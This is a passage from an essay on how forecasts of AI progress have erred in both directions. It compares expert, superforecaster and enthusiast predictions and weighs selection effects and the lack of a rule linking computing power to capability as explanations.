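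Recent forecasts of AI progress have been both too slow and too fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. Todd's own 2025 forecasts were also too slow. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which superintelligence arrives within three years, was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%.

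### Could one explanation cover both errors?

The simplest explanation is that the surviving 1990s forecasts come from enthusiasts who chose to publish, while the tournament and the panel collected the views of people who were invited. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar groups and found that about half the surveys gave later dates, with an overall difference of around a decade.

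Both periods also had some forecasters who were too optimistic and others who were too cautious. Moravec's skeptical colleagues expected to wait centuries, and in 2025 the most enthusiastic people were still too early. Much of the apparent swing from optimism to caution may therefore come from whose forecasts were recorded.

The enthusiasts' errors did shrink, however. Yudkowsky predicted seven to nine years in 2001, and 25 have already passed, about three times as long. The 75% figure for *AI 2027* means progress took only about a third longer than its scenario allowed. The later forecasters would be expected to do better, because they had working systems to measure and were looking only a year or two ahead.

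Differences in who was chosen don't explain why experts who worked on AI every day underestimated its progress in their 2022 forecasts. A general preference for the status quo doesn't explain it either, because the tournament's participants overestimated progress on climate technology. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually removed.

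A better explanation for the experts' errors is that nobody had a tested rule for predicting AI's abilities from computing power, so forecasters had to guess. The early forecasters assumed that a computer as fast as a brain would soon think like one, and their predictions were too early. Forecasters around 2020 had watched AI improve for years while remaining unreliable, and they expected additional computing power to achieve less than it did. This explanation fits errors in either direction, so it doesn't help predict whether the next forecast will be too early or too late.

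Forecasters now get some of the quick feedback that Armstrong and Sotala said was missing, and have adjusted their forecasts slightly in response. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts raised their average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity. Superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

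The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the experts put the chance of that at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.
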